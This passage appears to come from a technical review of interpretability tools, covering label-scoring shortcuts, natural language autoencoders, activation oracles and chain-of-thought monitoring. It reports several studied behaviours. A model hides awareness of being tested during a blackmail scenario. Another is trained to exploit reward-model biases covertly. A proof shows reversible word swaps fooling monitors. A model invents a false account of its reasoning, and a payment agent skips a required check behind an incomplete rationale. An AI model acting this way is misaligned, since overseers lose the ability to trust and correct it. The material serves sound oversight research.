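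Chen gave the rule some help by supplying the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A second version used only the marks. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but had no clear advantage on a much smaller set of tests from Gemma-2-2B.

Simulation has a similar weakness when the passages are cut around the strongest activation. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the peak falls on the ninth token in 91% of them. Always predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

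In OpenAI's data, each neuron's five most strongly activating passages come first in the file. A prediction based only on this order, with uniform activity in those five passages and none in the others, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't have the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this shortcut.

None of this proves that the language models ignored the labels. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests with the same pattern of marks in both kinds of passage, the counting rule's score fell to chance (0.499). Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so the model had probably not been relying on the marks. The evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear, because it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked, but these passages may have been harder to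 judge.

The risk is greater if developers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages without labels, and it scored 83% as high as the same model trained with labels.

### A minimum standard for label scores

Chen proposes two conditions that a score must meet before it counts as evidence about a label:

score with the real label > best explanation-free baseline

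score with a shuffled label ≤ best explanation-free baseline

The baseline is the highest score on the same test from a set of rules, chosen beforehand, that use neither the label nor the passage. Comparing a score with the baseline shows whether the way the test was built could explain it. A shuffled label is one that belongs to a different feature, and testing with it checks that the scorer's advantage comes from the label. If a scorer does just as well with the wrong label, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as an unusual word in the passage.

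To test whether a scorer could pass, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random positions, so the peak could fall anywhere. Always predicting the central token scored 0.003 on these windows. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers instead of generating text, had an average correlation of 0.331 over 49 features when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the content of the labels.

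Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages, at 0.478, but the central-token rule scored 0.720 on them. Jev's score there therefore fails the standard, even though its lower score passes. A score is almost meaningless unless the baseline is reported beside it.

A test with shortcuts may still rank features correctly. Jev's scores on the two kinds of passage had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test that Chen planned in advance did not show that the position of the peak changed the order of the features. Removing the clue in the marks also barely changed the gap between two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. Chen therefore does not claim that published rankings are wrong. However, the planned test may have been too weak to find a problem. Chen ran 200 trials with a position clue deliberately added for half of the features, and the test never detected the clue.

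### How much scores depend on the pipeline

Comparing runs shows how much a score depends on choices that should not matter, but it can't reveal a shortcut that is present in every run. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the process at a time: the source of the text, the random sample of activating passages, the explainer or the wording of the label.

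They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

If one feature scores 0.9 in every run and another scores 0.5 in every run, the ICC is 1. If they keep swapping places between runs, the ICC is close to 0, and estimates can be slightly negative. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

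| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection, as one would hope, but a new sample of passages changed the order of the features almost completely. With both methods, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would. Agreement was also low when the source of the text changed. That is easier to excuse, since a feature that responds to computer code may really be inactive on Wikipedia, but the top features also did not match between two collections of general web text.

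Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. It had agreed best with human raters in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but that comparison used a single set-up, so it would not have revealed this problem.

Researchers often use these scores to decide which sparse autoencoder design is better. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did, on every test and for both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. These shares are approximate because the experiments used one scorer and at most 267 features at a time.

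Averages over many features were more stable. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. An overseer that chooses one feature to watch because its label scored well is relying on an individual score, which is less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new samples of passages before trusting it.

A plain average can also hide poor results on the most active features, because it gives them no more weight than features that are hardly ever active. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activity on each input were systematically harder to interpret. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones supplied 7.8% of the activity.

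### Good scores from random networks

A label can get a good score even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for the features.

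In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, features from the random networks had fuzzing scores close to those of features from the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models. When the researchers fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token as a control, the scores fell almost to chance. The test could therefore detect a complete absence of pattern but not a lack of learning.

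The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about its input. If the word "bank" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "bank". Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones.

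The label "the word 'bank'" may be accurate for a feature of a random network without describing anything the network learned to do. Heap and colleagues recommend scoring a random network alongside the trained one and separately measuring how abstract the features are. An overseer looking for a feature that represents deception needs the measure of abstractness, because a feature that responds to the word "lie" could score just as well.

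### What a feature responds to and what it does

These tests all concern when a feature is active, but an overseer often wants to know what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" predicts the activations equally well in both cases.

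Bills and colleagues did propose a test of effects, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the target model runs, then measures D, the average change in the model's probabilities for the next token. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which compares this change with the effect of fixing the neuron at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

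A score of 1 means the predicted activations can replace the real ones without changing the model's output, and a score of 0 means they do no better than the average activation. The test took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues tested the effects of OpenAI's labelled neurons more directly. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran this test for concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, using the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for each concept.

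On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. The labels worked somewhat better for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the labels had missed neurons that mattered. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that the poor results were due partly to the neurons themselves and not only to the labels.

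Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. No simple description of the input fits it, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. For features like this, they wrote labels based on what the model generated when they strengthened the feature. The intervention score measures how much more likely the label seems to a scorer that reads this text than to one that reads the model's normal output:

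intervention score = average of log P(label | altered text) − average of log P(label | normal text)

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that are hard to explain from their inputs can be explained by their effects. The intervention score also distinguished a trained autoencoder from a randomly initialised one. Scores should be compared at equal intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same word endlessly, which is easy to label but reveals little about the model's normal behaviour.

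### Agents that form and test hypotheses

An agent can write new passages to look for counterexamples, whereas a one-shot explainer sees only the passages it is given. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neuron responded. MAIA, an early agent for image models, could generate and edit pictures to test its ideas about a neuron. *SAGE* (2025) divides the work of labelling language-model features among four roles. An explainer proposes labels, a designer writes test passages, an analyser examines the resulting activations, and a reviewer decides whether to accept, reject or refine each label.

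*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system called InterpAgent. For each proposed label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched prompts that should not. It ranks the labels on seven measures, identifies weaknesses in the best ones, and revises them. One feature's original label was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found through testing that the feature mainly responded to informal French. When two different labels do equally well, InterpAgent reports both.

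A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the improvement because a feature can have several revisions but only one original label. The French feature, for example, had four revisions, so if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The seven measures also include detection and fuzzing, so the faults of those two methods can carry over to the agent.

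Giving an agent more freedom to experiment does not always improve its explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the attention heads and other components that models use for six tasks, such as working out who received a gift in a sentence. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, including experiments. A one-shot version, given a fixed set of experimental results, matched human researchers' published explanations about as well as the agent did.

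Agreement with published work was a poor test. Claude showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention only 42% of the time in 150 new passages. Haklay and colleagues suggest checking instead whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another.

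In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the task by giving ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking them to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test passages and saw which features responded. The researchers then measured how well each chosen feature separated the concept from similar text, and whether strengthening the feature made the model write about the concept.

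The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating text, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best agent score on changing what the model wrote was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. Strengthening the agent's features raised the judge's 0-to-4 rating of the concept's presence by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features.

Some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for this purpose, so the comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread their measurements. A simpler obstacle was that the agents could only observe activations during the search and could not strengthen a feature to see what happened. InterpAgent can do this, but by default it does not use the results to rank its labels. An agent that chooses labels using only activations can correct a label that is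 too broad, as in the French example, and still be wrong about what the feature does.

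## Explanations trained so that another model can reconstruct an internal state

A label describes one neuron or feature, but an activation usually combines many features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation in prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, after using it in Anthropic's pre-release safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The score measures only sufficiency, meaning how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description, so a false description can still score well.

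### From activation to text and back

An NLA, like a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild an activation from a restricted code, but its code is a short English text. The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations. The verbalizer (the explainer) turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor (the machine reader) turns the text back into an activation.

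1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer. For the main Claude NLAs, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. They rescale h to a length of 1, so only its direction matters.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector. Each token normally enters a model as a list of numbers, and for one special token the researchers replace that list with a scaled copy of h. The verbalizer then writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages.
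3. The reconstructor, which lacks all the layers after the one that produced h, reads the description. A learned linear formula converts its final activation into an estimate of h, written AR(z).
4. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the estimate, which is called the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to h. The verbalizer outputs words, which regression cannot adjust directly, so it uses reinforcement learning instead. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards.

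The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means they are perfect. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

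### Why the descriptions stay readable

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early experiments, the text became garbled during training even though the FVE rose.

The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at a random point and asked which four or five features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 saw only the passages, so the verbalizer was initially trained on its guesses about what another model might be computing.

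Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. During this stage, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its earlier style. The divergence measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the supervised stage. A strange string of symbols might help the reconstructor, but the penalty lowers the reward for it if the earlier version would almost never have written it.

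These measures slow the decline in readability, but writing quality still fell steadily during training. Paraphrase tests found little sign of a hidden code, though the researchers think one would probably develop with enough optimisation. The verbalizer could also cheat by copying out the passage. It sometimes quotes sentences, but the limit of about 500 tokens prevents it from copying a longer passage in full.

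Compute requirements limit how an overseer can use the method. Reinforcement learning for one open model, Gemma-3-27B, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and an overseer has to choose which tokens to describe.

### Findings that other evidence confirmed

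Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language the model later used and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

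This persistence in the descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

The couplet about the rabbit allowed a more direct test. Besides changing "rabbit" to "mouse", the researchers changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and the reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations. The difference between them, Δ, points from the rabbit version to the mouse version. The researchers added it to Claude's own activation at the end of the first line, with α setting the strength:

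new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The activation the NLA described therefore influenced the rhyme, although the description may have captured only part of the plan.

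The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

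### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so overseers want to detect the suspicion even when the model never mentions it. In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

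Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often transcripts showed suspicion of a test. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted it as showing suspicion if at least one description referred to a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, where Claude never voiced any suspicion, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for conversations with ordinary users.

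A transcript counts as suspicious if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so rare errors add up. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, it found suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens described were often outside the relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons. Measured suspicion rose when they strengthened Claude's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. More realistic prompts also tended to lower measured suspicion.

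### Auditing agents with and without the tool

The auditing experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

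Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect odd behaviours to a cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It gave no benefit to agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they often found the fictional study almost immediately.

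The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the fictional study. Its descriptions may have drawn on those traces as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the clue was real either way, but it matters to anyone who treats a description as a reading of one particular activation.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

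Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims and check each one against the passage. The passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of records that the passage did not mention.

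The researchers therefore look for themes and for claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. Recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because a single verbalizer may repeat the same mistake on similar activations.

The released NLAs for open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them and found that the passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. A judge that saw only the description could still pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one passage, a performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description instead gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", though two of these surnames resemble the real one.

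With more training, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat for Anthropic's Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as training raised the FVE, but the descriptions also became more useful to a judge.

Besides rewarding false text that helps the reconstructor, the score can fail to reward text that is true and informative. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that could have led to description z. When every activation has length 1, the lowest error that even a perfect reconstructor can expect is:

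lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, as do all four directions. The error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description. Here "east or west" does help, because the reconstructor can use it to rule out some readings of the noisy copy. With this reward, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims was lower than in the researchers' ordinary NLAs for all three models, though still above half: 72% instead of 84% for Qwen, 61% instead of 78% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% for Apertus. Usefulness was similar.

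### The reconstructor as a check on single claims

If the reconstructor depended on true claims and ignored false ones, it could be used to check whether claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual transcripts were noisy, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

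Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims to false alternatives instead of deleting them. Among 1,517 specific claims by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because in a control test the method recovered a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the general subject.

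An overseer can therefore infer very little about any one sentence in a description from a high score for the whole. For example, "The user is asking about medication" may account for nearly all of the score, while "the model plans to hide the dosage" has no measurable effect on it.

### An autoencoder that started from false descriptions

One experiment tested how far an explanation's truth can diverge from its usefulness for reconstruction. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. The control started from Claude's ordinary descriptions of passages. The other started from false descriptions, which Claude wrote after being told to identify each passage's important features and then write something related to them but completely false. One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art. Claude's false description traced the craft to 14th-century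 Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of materials that included glue and plastic.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each NLA's claims about 1,000 new passages. The researchers used "plausible" to mean true of the passage, rather than convincing.

| Starting descriptions | FVE after supervised training | FVE at the end | True claims after supervised training | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
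| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The control's claims also became less accurate as its score improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee that a monitor can tell true accounts from false ones.

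There are two likely explanations. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word may contain much of what the reconstructor needs. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary descriptions, which covers the last token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern. If passages about dogs always led to claims about cats, the word "cats" would be as informative to the reconstructor as "dogs".

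Training did remove text that carried no information. In another version, the researchers ended every starting description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another, whereas a false sentence survives if it varies with the passage, because it then does help.

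The experiment used a single small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's set-up. Even its control was much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA, so a larger model might recover better after starting with false explanations. Nobody would choose to start that way in practice. The experiment shows what kinds of explanation can score well, but not what ordinary training produces. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than either of the small NLAs, but its claims were true far more often.

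### The argument that reconstruction identifies without explaining

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this gap is built into the method. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The score measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs to know which activation it is, but not what it does in the target model.
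3. A description can pick out an activation and still say nothing, or something false, about what the activation does.
4. A clause about what the activation does therefore earns credit only if its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the original, and its truth does not matter.
5. So a good score shows that the description identifies the activation, but it does not show that the description explains it correctly.

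Their example describes a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, and the second explains its role. If the first part is enough for the reconstruction, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

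One reply is that the words did matter, because when Anthropic changed "reward" to "penalty", the target model produced more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but deny that it supports the score. They argue that the edited word led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that a false word leading to the same region would have scored just as well. The evidence about the activation's role came from steering the target model and observing what it did.

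Another reply is that Anthropic supported its main findings with independent methods. For example, the faulty training data confirmed the diagnosis of language switching. Šekrst and Geld agree that this is the right way to use the tool, and they acknowledge that Anthropic does not treat reconstruction as proof. They are concerned about cases that have no independent test. A state described as Claude's belief that it is being tested could instead represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark. Making a prompt more realistic would affect all three in the same way.

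An overseer who only wants to know which test results to distrust could act on any of the three readings, because each distinguishes tests from real use. But accusing a model of hiding its suspicions requires evidence for the first reading, which the NLA alone cannot provide.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the claims in the deletion experiment were all about the input text. Removing true claims did more damage, but this doesn't show that the score tracks truth for claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the kind an overseer most needs to check.

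In the proposed test for that kind of claim, the overseer edits the explanatory clause and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, which should count as unverified. If it does, the overseer steers the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts. This takes much less work than searching for the relevant state from scratch, but someone has to do it for each claim that matters.

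### What a monitor can learn from the descriptions

Denamganaï proves a related point. Suppose f is a rule that swaps words in a reversible way, such as exchanging "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they occur. Apply f to everything the verbalizer (AV) writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads the text. The reconstruction is then:

AR(f⁻¹(f(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The swap leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the loss and the FVE stay the same too. But a monitor that reads the words literally would now get the opposite of the original meaning. The supervised start and the penalty for drift make such a swap unlikely in practice, but the proof shows that the reconstruction score cannot detect one.

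Denamganaï also tested what monitors learn from released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using just over 90 real conversations for each model. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation and several false versions that changed one or two details. Monitors ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Denamganaï then calculated each monitor's normalised gain over its score when given evidence from the wrong conversation.

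A language model monitor that read the NLA's descriptions had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript instead. The descriptions seldom let the monitor settle the details of a conversation, but they worked much better when it only had to recognise which conversation an account was about, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

An overseer who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA to check such details, so a second test covered something that the transcript could not settle. The target model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï reran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the activation, could detect this influence, so the activation contained the information. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the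 hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of that information.

Both target models were small, and an NLA for a larger model might describe a hint's influence. But here, a monitor that found no mention of a hint would have been wrong to conclude that the hint had no effect.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An overseer often has a specific question that an NLA's description may not address. An activation oracle can directly answer a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" from one or more activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these oracles without a reconstruction step, using about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations.

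The oracles could answer questions quite unlike those in their training. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind.

NLAs can also recover such secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, so they were clearly informative, even though the reconstruction score may not guarantee that.

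A question can also lead the oracle towards an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible reply without using the activation. An NLA receives no such cue, so a mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, called text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. Its answer then reveals nothing that the transcript would not.

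In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then answers questions using only those concepts, which makes its answers easier to trace. The encoder never sees the question, so it cannot tailor the concepts to a particular answer. The encoder and decoder first train together to predict the text that follows a passage. The decoder then trains on questions about what the target model assumes about its users.

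In one test, the target model received a secret shortcut to a question about prime numbers. When asked how it found the answer, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the shortcut. It did best when the researchers removed the limit on active concepts, but then they could no longer trace its answer.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of the 50 cases. An auditor can look up this kind of evidence, which neither an NLA nor an oracle provides. But the support is weak here because the concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, and the auditor again has to rely on an automatic label being accurate.

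A harder test is whether such tools help a reader predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from realistic prompts and measured how they changed when the prompt changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two of the code's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, using the transcript either alone or with the help of an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

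None of the three tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools had helped in earlier auditing experiments, but in those, researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the model. The tools' text nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases, so the reader still had to work out the cause itself.

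## Legibility and coverage: reasoning text read by AI monitors

AI monitors typically read an agent's chain of thought, not a description of its activations. This text can leave out the reasoning that mattered or express it in a form the monitor can't follow.

An agent that pays a company's bills receives an invoice with a new bank account number. Company rules require a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new account. The agent skips the call because it would make the payment late, and writes only, "The invoice matches the purchase order and the amount is correct, so I'll pay it." This text is highly legible, since any reader can follow it, but its coverage is poor because it omits the reasoning that decided the outcome. If the agent instead writes "acct ≠ file, no ring, ddl" among pages of similar shorthand, coverage is complete, but a monitor that can't work out the shorthand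 gets no information from it.

Monitorability is broader than legibility or coverage. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor that compared the payment record with the phone log would catch both payments without reading any reasoning. Even a clear and complete text may not be enough if the monitor is too weak to see the problem, or if reading the text leads it to abandon a correct verdict.

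### How a model grades legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) chose to measure legibility and coverage partly because nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, which would require reading a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Their paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on each property. The legibility score measures whether the person who set the task could follow the text unaided. The coverage score measures whether that person could reach the model's answer from the text without adding any non-trivial step.

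The prompt includes worked examples about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, where the model correctly answers that the longest side is 5.

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and shows all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but never mentions the theorem | 4 | 3 |
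| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers in the calculation | 2 | 2 |
| Consists of random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the full correct reasoning, then rejects it for an invented "law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks because the grader looks only for the reasoning needed to reach the correct answer. A separate test checks whether the text agrees with the answer. Almost any AI monitor could read the German example, but the researchers scored legibility for a human reader and thought a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language anyway. They regard the result as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

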